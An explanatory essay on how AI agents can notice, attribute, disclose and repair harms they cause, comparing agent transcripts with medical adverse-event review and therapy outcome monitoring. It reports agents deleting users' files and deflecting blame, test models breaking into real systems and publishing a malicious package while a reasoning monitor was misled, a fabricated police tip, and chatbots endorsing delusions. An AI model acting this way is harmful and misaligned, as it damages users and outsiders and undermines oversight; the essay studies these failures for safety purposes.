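# Teaching AI agents to notice and own harms they themselves cause

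## From harm to repair: the four steps and a worked case

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Agents sometimes cause harm by deleting files that someone needed, writing to the wrong person, or giving advice that leaves someone worse off. Much safety research aims to prevent such harm. This section covers what an agent should do once the harm has happened. It should notice the harm, work out whether its own action was the cause, tell the people affected, and put right what it can.

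Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem for much longer. Doctors and nurses injure some of the patients they treat, and hospitals have developed definitions, record searches and reporting rules for these injuries. Some, but not all, of this carries over to agents. A case from September 2026 is a good place to start.

### The deleted files

A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The first ten of eleven jobs went fine. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix the copies, test the result, and leave the original working environment alone.

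The eleventh job was to rebuild the test copy, called the "mirror". It contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. These led to the developer's real files. Antipov (2026) reports in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the agent found an existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement that would delete the old copy. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions in place, followed them, and deleted the files they led to.

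The deletion took 103 seconds, and the script's log lists 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and needed to be deleted anyway. The other 48,218 were the live project. The script also reached the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps a project's history. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone. The developer had no current copy on a remote server.

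By the time the agent wrote to the developer, the script had finished. The agent addressed the developer by first name, asked them to stop and read, and went on, "I broke something" (English wording from Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*).

This account rests on the developer's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The press reports rely on the same post and on one another, so their number adds little evidence. The outline is still believable, because deleting through a link is a long-known way to lose files and the developer admits the embarrassing detail of having no backup, but the exact counts call for more caution.

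### Detect, attribute, disclose, repair

The case divides into four steps. Detection is finding out that something has gone wrong, and attribution is judging what caused it. Disclosure is telling the people affected what happened and why. Repair is reversing, limiting or compensating for the damage.

The agent in this story did well on two of the four steps. It attributed the loss to its own action, a judgement that needs more causal analysis than three words can convey, and it disclosed the loss immediately and unambiguously. It detected the loss too late to save anything. Unfortunately, neither Antipov nor InternetUA explains how the agent noticed, which is the detail most worth knowing. Repair hardly got started, because the script had left the project empty and destroyed the local history from which a developer would normally restore the files. Reddit users suggested recovery software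 or the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps.

Other reports show agents failing at different points. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes noticing an odd number in an editor's sidebar and finding that Git had stopped tracking 876 files (181,122 lines), though the files were still on the disk. Claude had not noticed the harm, but when spikelab asked it to investigate, it checked the log of past changes and soon attributed the harm to one of them.

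On a Google developer forum, a user called Saw_Moe posted an agent's confession to deleting a week of work. The agent wrote that it had accidentally run a command that deleted the entire web-app folder. In the next sentence, it said the command, which had by then been running for more than sixteen minutes, "went rogue". The agent disclosed the deletion in a frank tone, but it partly blamed the command for carrying out the agent's own instructions.

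Repair can also cause harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that tried to undo a small error and created a large one, because it mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

An agent could also fail only at disclosure. Suppose it deletes a folder, notices the mistake, restores everything from a backup and says nothing. The owner never learns that the agent deletes through junctions, so they can't prevent it from happening again, when there may be no backup.

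Detection has to come first, because the other three steps depend on it, but those three don't have to follow a set order. An agent that sees files vanishing should stop and say so, even if it doesn't yet know why.

### Harm, error and blame

The medical word for harm that comes from treatment is *iatrogenic*, from the Greek for "physician" and "origin". Morris, McCloskey and Bulman (2022), in *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care*, trace its first explicit use to a 1924 psychiatry textbook, where it referred to harm done by a doctor's words when patients reacted badly to hearing a diagnosis. After the Second World War, when doctors were prescribing large amounts of penicillin, often wrongly, medical writers began using the word for harm from drugs and procedures. The older sense is relevant to AI because many agents affect people only by writing to them.

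Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023), in *Patient Safety and the Question of Dignitary Harms*, define iatrogenic harm as harm that results from medical actions or inactions rather than from the patient's underlying condition. The definition does not require that anyone made a mistake.

Researchers who count such injuries call them adverse events. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of hospital records, counted an injury if medical management, rather than the disease, caused it and it lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, repeats one of the study's cases. A patient had a stroke during an angiography, which was done to examine the blood vessels of the heart. The patient needed the examination and was not at high risk of a stroke, and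 the doctors did the procedure in the standard way. The care probably still caused the stroke, even though there was no error.

An error is a planned action that does not go as intended, or a plan that was wrong for its purpose. Swaminath and Raguram (2010), in *Medical errors*, define an error by how skilled peers would have judged the act at the time, regardless of its consequences. Errors often have no consequences. In another of PSNet's examples, a nurse brings a patient's pills to the other patient in a shared room, who sees that they aren't his, doesn't take them, and tells the nurse. Hospitals call this a near miss, because the error harmed nobody but a more confused patient might have swallowed the pills.

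An error does not always mean that someone is to blame. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, defines negligence as a failure to use the care that a reasonably prudent person would use in similar circumstances, and many errors involve no such failure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that poor equipment, training or organisation can lead a well-meaning person into a preventable error even when no one was careless.

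Swaminath and Raguram use "adverse event" only for harm that follows from an error, while in the Betsy Lehman Center's glossary the term implies neither error nor negligence. The wider sense suits agents better, because an agent that looks only for its own mistakes will miss any harm it caused by acting reasonably. Such harm makes up a sizeable share of adverse events in medicine. Swaminath and Raguram report that the Harvard reviewers judged only 69% of adverse events preventable.

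The patient-safety literature mostly uses "harm" to mean bodily injury, so the word needs a broader meaning here. Mitchell and colleagues discuss one from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who in one sense of the word counts as harm anything that thwarts or sets back a person's interests. That includes a lost week of work or a private message sent to the wrong inbox. An agent's self-caused harm is then harm that would not have occurred, or would have been smaller, had the agent acted differently.

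Medicine calls a harm that could have been made less severe, though not prevented, an "ameliorable" adverse event. PSNet describes a patient with newly diagnosed heart failure who goes home on furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, with a cardiology visit in four weeks and no blood test before then. Ten days later the patient is in the emergency department with kidney injury and critically low potassium. Nobody could have ruled out those side effects, but a test within the first week could have made them much less severe. Prescribing the drug was fine, but nobody arranged an early check. Agents that finish a job and move on can fail in the same way.

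With the deleted files, the harm was the loss of the live project, and the error was a script that did not treat junctions as links. If the mirror had held no junctions, the same script would have deleted 7,332 stale files and done no harm. Reddit commenters mostly blamed the developer for letting an agent near working files without a remote copy. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files a command can reach, does not run on Windows without an extra Linux layer. Even if all of this is right, the agent's script still deleted the files. Owning a harm here means accepting that one's own action caused it, saying so, and acting on that, which doesn't require deciding who was at fault.

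### What an agent can see of its own effects

The software around an agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads its context, which is text containing the task and the steps so far, then writes some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to delete a folder. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model writes a closing message without a tool call.

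An agent therefore learns about the world mainly from what its tools return. Many delete commands return nothing when they succeed, even if they deleted the wrong thing. The model also doesn't usually watch a command run. In the simplest setup, it produces no output until the result arrives, so it can't reconsider forty seconds into a 103-second script. The total in the script's log was more than seven times the size of the old mirror, which could have warned a reader who compared the two figures, but only after the script had run.

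The context also has a maximum length, so on a long task the software may drop or summarise earlier steps. A summary might include the fact that the agent rebuilt a folder but omit the exact command. If the damage surfaces two hundred steps later, the agent may see the broken project but not the command that broke it. It could then easily conclude that someone else broke the project, or that it was broken from the start.

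Some products save notes between sessions, but many agents start each session with an empty context. Suppose such an agent changes a payroll script on Tuesday and the wrong payments go out on Thursday. Nothing prompts the agent to check, and if somebody opens a new session to ask about the payments, the agent that answers has no record of Tuesday's change. A record outside the model helps. In spikelab's case, the agent didn't need to remember the bad change because it was in the log.

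FSU College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions* gives an unknown drug reaction as an example of an unavoidable adverse event. Once the reaction is on the patient's chart, giving the drug again is an error. Similarly, an agent with no memory or written record of a harm it caused can't use that experience to avoid causing it again.

### Where the comparison with clinicians is weak

Much of how medicine handles harm depends on clinicians having a licence, a career and a lasting memory, and an agent has none of these. A doctor who conceals a serious harm may lose the right to practise. A doctor who sees the same patients for ten years will hear about many late effects even if the hospital has no system for finding them. Doctors also remain troubled by these harms after work. Swaminath and Raguram open their article with the surgeon Atul Gawande's description of "a sense of shame like a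 burning ulcer".

But shame also makes errors hard to talk about. A "just culture", in which staff feel able to report their own errors while reckless conduct still has consequences, is partly meant to make speaking up less risky. It isn't obvious how much of this applies to AI agents, which have no professional licence to lose. If an agent hides harm or plays it down, the cause is more likely to be its training, which a promise not to punish those who report would not change by itself.

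The agent has one advantage over the doctor. Its transcript, the full record of its reasoning, actions and tool results in a task, can hold every command exactly as it ran, while a hospital chart holds what someone found time to write down. The transcript helps only if somebody keeps it and shows it to a reader when the harm appears. The agent can't ensure this alone, since its session may be over by then. The companies and people who run agents can, because they will still be there, and they have reputations to lose. They have to build in any follow-up that a clinician would do from memory or conscience.

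## Finding harm by searching the records

Waiting for reports is the obvious way to find out about harm, but reports don't show how much harm went unreported. Hospital staff file an incident report when they see that a patient has been harmed, or nearly harmed, and the people responsible for safety use the reports to prevent the next case. A company that runs agents does something similar when it relies on complaints from users or on what the agent admits in its closing message. To measure how much harm the reports miss, someone has to find the harm another way and then check which cases anyone reported.

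### What incident reports miss

The US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) has done this twice. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Physicians reviewed the patients' records and found 302 harms, of which 128 were serious adverse events and 174 were temporary harms that needed treatment. The investigators then described each harm to the hospital where it happened and asked whether any of the hospital's incident reporting systems had captured it.

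The hospitals responded about 293 of the harms. Staff had reported 40 of them, an estimated 14%, and only two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled the patient. Four patients bled to death after receiving blood thinners, and staff reported none of those deaths. Harms went unreported even though all 189 hospitals that responded had an incident reporting system. Administrators at the 34 hospitals with at least one reported harm said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of what to report.

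HHS OIG also asked why the other harms went unreported. For 62% of all harms, administrators thought that staff hadn't seen the event as reportable. Sometimes there was no visible error (12% of all harms), or the harm was an expected side effect (another 12%). In other cases the harm was slight or staff had already dealt with it (11%), it happened too often to stand out (8%), or it appeared only after the patient had gone home (5%). Another 25% were the kinds of harm that staff normally report, and administrators suspected that people were short of time or assumed a colleague would report it.

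These are administrators' guesses about their colleagues, made about two years after the event, so they are weak evidence about motives. An administrator may not know, for instance, that a nurse kept quiet out of fear. But the guesses fit what staff reported, which was every fall in the sample but only one of 17 harms from catheters. A fall is a single, obvious event, whereas a catheter infection is common and develops over days.

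An agent's closing message could have similar gaps. If the agent followed its instructions and no command failed, it has no error to mention. If a warning appears on every run, the agent may treat it as normal. Harm can also surface after the session ends, as it can after a patient's discharge.

The second study traced harms from October 2018, when a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients came to harm, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals missed half of these harms. It's hard to say how much of the rise from 14% captured to half is real, because the 2025 study also gave hospitals credit for harms picked up by "other surveillance systems". HHS OIG's overview page, *Adverse Events*, describes the new results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier. The main reason for missing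 harm was also the same as before. Staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, and HHS OIG blames narrow definitions for much of this.

Even when hospitals capture a harm, they often don't change their policies or make the outside reports that rules require. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported harms and changed policy after five. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion memo to the second study, covers 94 captured harms. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and hospitals reported five.

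### Looking for clues in charts

The alternative is to search patients' records whether or not anyone has complained. Reading every chart in full would take far too long, so reviewers look for clues. The best-known method is the Global Trigger Tool, developed by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit. A "trigger" is an entry that tends to appear in a chart after something has gone wrong. One example is naloxone, which reverses the effects of opioids. A patient who suddenly needs it on a surgical ward may have had too much morphine.

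Under Griffin and Resar's manual for the tool, the hospital draws a random sample of discharged patients' charts, typically 20 a month. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately check each chart against a list of about fifty triggers, spending no more than twenty minutes per chart. Besides naloxone, the list includes vitamin K (which counteracts the blood thinner warfarin), very low blood sugar, a return to the operating theatre, and readmission within 30 days.

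A trigger doesn't prove harm. A patient on warfarin might get vitamin K because of a dangerous bleed, or because a surgeon wants the blood to clot normally before an operation. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the surrounding notes and test results, then judge whether the patient was harmed, whether the harm came from care or from the illness, and how severe it was. The two nurses compare their findings, and a physician confirms or corrects what they agree on. The reviewers never have to decide whether anyone made an error, which removes one of the most common reasons for not reporting.

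HHS OIG found its 302 harms in much the same way. Nurses screened the charts with a modified version of the tool. Investigators also picked out patients who returned to hospital within 30 days or whose billing records listed a diagnosis that was absent on admission. Together they referred 420 cases, about half the sample, to the physicians.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen and colleagues (2011) used three methods to look for adverse events among the same 795 patients in three American hospitals. Voluntary reports identified four events, a computer search of billing codes identified 35, and the Global Trigger Tool identified 354. About a third of admissions involved an adverse event.

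In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), Bates and colleagues used a similar method, in which nurses screened for triggers and physicians made the final judgement. They covered 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018 and found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of them. This rate is lower than Classen's third, but the hospitals and the details of the method differ, so it doesn't show that care improved. The physicians judged fewer than one in four of the adverse events preventable, so a search for mistakes alone would have missed most of the harm.

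The tool covers harm from things that staff did, but mostly leaves out harm from things they failed to do, such as the missing blood test for the heart-failure patient on furosemide. Reviewers also can't find harm that nobody wrote down. This limits the comparison with voluntary reports, because the 354 events include only those that left a trace in the chart, and the true number is presumably higher.

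### Searching transcripts

Software can search far more agent transcripts than nurses could search charts. Anthropic has tried this on a very large scale. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published on 9 September 2026, concerns tests in which Claude models had to break into a practice target and retrieve secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Several of them broke into the systems of real organisations, in some cases while reasoning that everything was simulated.

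To save time, Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on 30 July. Even a more capable agent would have missed a fourth incident, from January, because the search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while putting together files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

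The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to security tests. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and this flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

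Like a chart review, this method starts with a quick filter and follows it with a closer look, but it relies on a different kind of clue. Many hospital triggers are things people do in response to harm, like giving an antidote. A web address in a transcript shows only that the agent had an opportunity to do harm outside its test environment. Searching for web addresses can therefore catch harm that nobody noticed or reacted to, but only harm of that one type. An agent that wipes a project on the user's own disk may never use a web address, so the first pass could exclude its transcript.

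For everyday agent work, a list closer to the hospital one would probably find more harm. Useful triggers might include an agent restoring files from a backup, a user asking where something has gone, or a person undoing the agent's changes an hour after it made them. Each could have an innocent explanation, as vitamin K does, so the flagged records would still need a second look.

The judges also differ. In the hospital studies, physicians judged other clinicians' care. At Anthropic, Claude judged transcripts of Claude, which include the agent's own explanation of what it was doing. Anthropic later tested whether newer monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one that worries the company most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The big search did find that incident, so a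 search can work despite this problem, but a judge should not take the agent's account on trust. Medical charts have a milder version of the problem, because the doctor who caused a harm may also have written the notes about it.

Reading a random sample of unflagged records can show how many incidents the first pass missed when the harm is common. A hospital could do this with charts that have no triggers. At the rate Bates and colleagues found, a month's sample of 20 charts should include about five patients who came to harm. Break-ins by agents are far rarer. If someone read 10,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found none, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000 by a standard rule of thumb, which would allow for some 140,000 incidents in the rest. For harms this rare, the quality of the clues matters much more.

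Some harm appears in neither kind of record, because a chart usually stops when the patient goes home and a transcript contains only what came back to the agent. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, the agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The agent then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Someone would have to ask the owners of those systems to learn how all this harmed them.

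### The false homicide tip

A month after the report on the break-ins, Anthropic disclosed a smaller case, which shows that a record can look fine and still contain evidence of harm. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips.

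The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that they didn't forbid submitting forms. So on the night of 18 July the model wrote that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

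Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, say they heard about it on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October, after the company had finished its technical review. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and objected that an AI system had presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a killing.

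The practical damage was small, partly by luck. Anthropic calls the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal, and Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that the model was probably just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. But an invented witness could have wasted detectives' time or raised a family's hopes.

The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip all along. The police had the text but no reason to think a machine had written it. Anyone who compared the tip with the page in Anthropic's transcript should have seen that it was made up, but nothing in the transcript was likely to prompt someone to read it. The model was supposed to be on the web, so a web address would not have stood out, and the model hadn't broken any of the listed rules. The September search was reported to have found nothing else as severe as the break-ins, which didn't rule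 out a made-up tip, since that is much less severe. A useful trigger for review would have been narrower, such as an agent submitting any form to a police force, court or hospital.

### Comparing before and after

All these searches find harm days or months late. An agent can catch some of it within minutes by recording the state of things before and after it acts and checking for changes it did not intend.

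For work on files, the first record could be a list of every file with its size and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. The agent should save this list where its next command can't reach it, and write down what it expects to happen, for example that the files in the old mirror will disappear and everything else will stay the same. After the command has run, the agent makes a second list, works out which files are new, missing or different, and crosses off the changes it expected. Any changes left are ones it didn't intend. The agent should also look into any expected change that hasn't happened, since that suggests the job failed.

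Comparing a list of expected changes with a list of actual changes from the file system is better than having the agent ask itself whether the job went well, because the second list doesn't depend on the agent's idea of what it did. But the agent still decides what to expect and which differences matter, so it could dismiss a real problem. The software around the agent could make the lists automatically and show the user any unexplained changes.

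A full comparison would have revealed the loss of the 48,000 deleted files but not prevented it. To save the files, the agent needed to compare earlier. It could have tried its script on a single folder with one junction in it and checked the result before going on, or had the script print the files it was going to delete, without deleting them, and noticed that the list was far too long. In a database, an agent can do a similar check by making a change inside a transaction, because the database doesn't make the change permanent until the agent confirms it. If the agent meant to update 40 customers and sees that it has updated 40,000, it can cancel the change.

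The comparison also depends on recording the right things. If the agent had listed only the files in the mirror, it would have found only the change it wanted, because the damage was on the other side of the junctions. An agent can't know in advance where a mistake will take effect, and listing an entire disk is slow. A reasonable compromise is to record the contents of its working folders in detail, and rough totals, such as the number of files and the free space, for everything else it has permission to change. Even a complete list of the project's files would have missed the problem in spikelab's repository, where only Git's tracking had changed.

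Other programs and people also change files on a shared machine. Comparing the files at two moments shows that something changed, but not who changed it. If others cause most of the differences, an agent may get used to dismissing differences, much as hospital staff stop reporting problems they see every week.

An agent often causes harm without making any unintended change that it could find. An agent that reads a file of passwords and repeats one in a public message may leave the file unchanged. An email to the wrong person adds only the expected item to the sent folder. The false tip changed a police database that the agent had no way to inspect. A faulty payroll script may differ from the old one only in the lines the agent meant to edit, and it harms nobody until it runs. If the agent failed to do something it should have done, there is no change to find. When an agent gives someone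 bad advice about their medicine, the harm is to the person who follows it and won't appear in a list of files.

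## Noticing that a person is getting worse

Someone who follows an agent's bad advice may sleep badly, fall out with their family or stop coping at work. Psychotherapists, who also work mainly through conversation, have to watch for the same kinds of harm. *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2009) puts the share of clients who deteriorate after starting therapy at 5 to 10%. Therapists commonly say they can tell when this happens.

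### What therapists notice

Hannan and colleagues (2005) tested that belief with 40 therapists, half trainees and half experienced professionals. Lambert, one of the experimenters, describes the study in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). For three weeks, the therapists predicted after each session whether the client would finish therapy worse off than at the start. They knew they were competing against a statistical method and that about 8% of clients would probably get worse. They also knew which questionnaire would determine the result, but they couldn't see their clients' scores.

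Of the 550 clients, 40 finished therapy worse off. The therapists had predicted this for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, so the experienced therapists identified none of the 40. The statistical method, using the clients' questionnaire answers, identified 36.

Other accounts give slightly lower figures for the method, though still far better than one in 40. Lambert's *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (2016) gives 85%. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) reports that 36 of 492 clients got worse and that the method could predict 86% of those cases by the third session.

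The therapists were still right about 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%, because most clients don't get worse and the therapists almost always predicted that they wouldn't. An AI model that never raised a concern about anyone could be similarly accurate, so accuracy is a bad way to judge whether a helper notices rare harm.

Optimism probably explains part of therapists' failure to notice when clients are getting worse. Lambert cites a survey in which 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none thought they were below average. Clients also make decline harder to notice by hiding their bad reactions during sessions.

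Hatfield and colleagues studied whether therapists notice that a client is worse today, which is easier than predicting how therapy will end. At a university counselling centre, clients filled in the same questionnaire before each session, but therapists often didn't enter the scores until after the session. The researchers picked 70 sessions at which the client scored clearly worse than at the first one, and read the therapists' notes. Only 15 of the notes (21%) mentioned a decline, and two recorded an improvement. They then looked at 41 cases in which the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, about twice the change that counts as meaningful. The notes mentioned a decline in 13 of these cases (32%).

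Therapists can notice a decline without recording it, so these figures may understate how many they noticed. But even if they noticed twice as many declines as they recorded, they missed more than a third of the steepest ones.

### A questionnaire at every session

In routine outcome monitoring, the client answers a short questionnaire before each session, which gives the therapist a measurement to compare with their own impression. Hannan's experiment used the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which takes about five minutes. Clients rate statements about the past week, such as "I feel blue", from "never" to "almost always". Total scores run from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. Lambert reports an average of about 81 for people in outpatient treatment and 45 for people who aren't in treatment. Measurement error is unlikely to explain a change of 14 points or more.

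The software compares each new score with the expected course of recovery for patients who started with a similar score. These expected courses come from more than 11,000 patients who answered the questionnaire during ordinary treatment (Probst, Kleinstäuber and colleagues, 2020, *Why are some cases not on track?*). The software alerts the therapist if the new score is much worse than expected, so a patient can set off an alert without getting worse. For example, if people who start at 90 usually fall to about 70 by the sixth session, someone who is still at 90 may need a different approach, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong.

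An alert doesn't show why the client is struggling, or whether the therapy is to blame. In some versions of the system, the client then answers a second questionnaire about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from other people, and recent events. Lambert describes a student who kept asking her therapist's opinion of wedding dresses. The therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert, her answers to the second questionnaire showed that she had little support. He realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that her mother used conversations about the wedding to raise doubts, and he suggested a session with the parents.

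Many alerts are false alarms in the sense that the client does not finish worse off. In the trials that Lambert describes, the system flagged roughly 20 to 40% of clients. When therapists received no feedback, about 20% of the flagged clients finished worse off and only 22% had a good outcome. Most of the others ended up roughly where they had started, and a therapist would want to know about them too.

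### Whether the alerts help

The most favourable results come from Lambert's group. In a pooled analysis of six of its trials, alerts combined with the second questionnaire and advice on what to do cut deterioration among flagged clients from 20.1% to 5.5% and raised the share with a good outcome from 22.3% to 55.5%. Feedback made little difference for clients who were already on course. Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, which is a good reason to look for independent reviews.

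Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, pooled 12 trials with 3,696 participants in its 2016 review *Using patient-reported outcome measures to monitor progress among adults*. The review found no evidence that feedback from these measures improved symptoms. The estimated benefit was 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. Cochrane rated the evidence as low quality, so this result doesn't rule out a small benefit.

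A later meta-analysis of 58 studies did find a benefit from progress feedback. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports its estimates as 0.15 standard deviations for all patients and 0.17 for those who were not improving as expected. The first figure means that the average patient with feedback did better than about 56% of patients without it. In some studies of people with severe disorders, feedback had no effect or may have done harm.

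Even the small benefit is uncertain, because most trials measured success with the same questionnaire they used for the feedback. Patients who know that their therapist is watching a score may answer differently. The benefit also depends on what the therapist can do with an alert. De Jong and colleagues cite research suggesting that a warning without instructions can demoralise the therapist.

The evidence that therapists miss deterioration is much stronger than the evidence that telling them about it helps patients. A designer who wants to copy this feedback system for AI should expect detecting deterioration and helping the person to be separate problems there too, and test them separately.

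### Women who reported harm from mesh

A questionnaire at least guarantees that somebody asks patients about harm. Without one, patients have to raise it themselves, often with the person who treated them. An Australian Senate inquiry in 2017 heard from hundreds of women about what happened when they raised it.

Surgeons began using transvaginal mesh, an implant for urinary incontinence and for pelvic organs that have dropped out of place, in 1996. Its severe complications became known years after its use had spread. In *Patients’ perspectives on quality and patient safety failures*, Motamedi, Degeling and Carter (2024) analysed more than 400 submissions from women and their advocates to an inquiry into the mesh. Women or their families described bad outcomes in 371 submissions and good outcomes in 49.

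Women said doctors had told them their symptoms were normal after surgery, extremely rare, or "all in their heads". One woman went to hospital by ambulance three times in pain. Staff gave her painkillers, sent her home, and later told her the good news that she didn't have cancer. When she got her records, she found that a doctor had implanted mesh without her knowledge or consent.

The treating doctor could decide whether a symptom was real, whether the mesh had caused it, and whether anyone else needed to hear about it. If the doctor answered no to any of these questions, safety staff had nothing to investigate. Many women didn't know that they could report directly to the national regulator. Others couldn't get the device details that the form asked for. Women also objected that health services looked at the proportion of patients harmed and paid too little attention to how many were harmed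 or how badly.

This evidence is biased, because people with serious complaints are more likely to write to an inquiry and the study gives only the women's side of these consultations. It can't show how common complications were, but it does show how a report of harm can go no further than the person who caused it. An agent could easily be in that person's position. If a user tells a chatbot that its advice made things worse, the chatbot decides how to respond, and often nobody else sees the message. Users should also be able to report the harm to a person without having to convince the chatbot first.

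### Distress and regret in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for harm of this kind in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", which they define as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

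A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment and on warning signs such as the user's vulnerability. It then summarised the behaviour. The researchers grouped the summaries and studied the patterns, so they didn't have to read people's private conversations.

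The ratings mostly measure potential. A conversation counted as severe "reality distortion potential" if, for example, the model confirmed a delusion, even if there was no sign that the user acted on it. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received this rating, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. That assumes the week in December was typical and that other chatbots behave like Claude, which may not be true.

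The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. The model treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took the answer as further evidence, and came back with a larger theory. In another group, the model assured people that they were prophets or divine beings. In the cases of reality distortion, the model rarely invented facts and much more often agreed too enthusiastically with what the user already believed.

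The researchers also looked for signs that users had been affected. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about one in 2,000) and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018% (about one in 5,500). In the second group, people had sent model-written messages to partners, former partners or relatives. Some regretted it immediately, saying that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

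By contrast, most people who had taken on false beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators. A system that waits for users to express regret would catch a badly worded breakup message but miss many of the delusions, which can do much more damage.

The rates are reported more precisely than the evidence supports. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and by this measure a "moderate" rating agrees with a "severe" one. The first filter also dropped about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

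### What a chatbot can and cannot see

A text chatbot's inability to see that someone is crying or hasn't washed for a week may matter less than it seems. Hannan's therapists could see their clients' faces and missed nearly every deterioration. The statistical method did better with only questionnaire answers, because each client had answered the same questions more than once and the method had data on how similar people usually progressed.

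A chatbot usually has neither kind of information. The person may already be in trouble at the first message, so there is no earlier state to compare with. After they close the window, the model receives no information about what they do next. Someone whose confrontation with a colleague went badly may never return to say so. This is one reason Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are too low. Privacy limits also restricted them to studying single conversations, so they couldn't follow one person from week to week.

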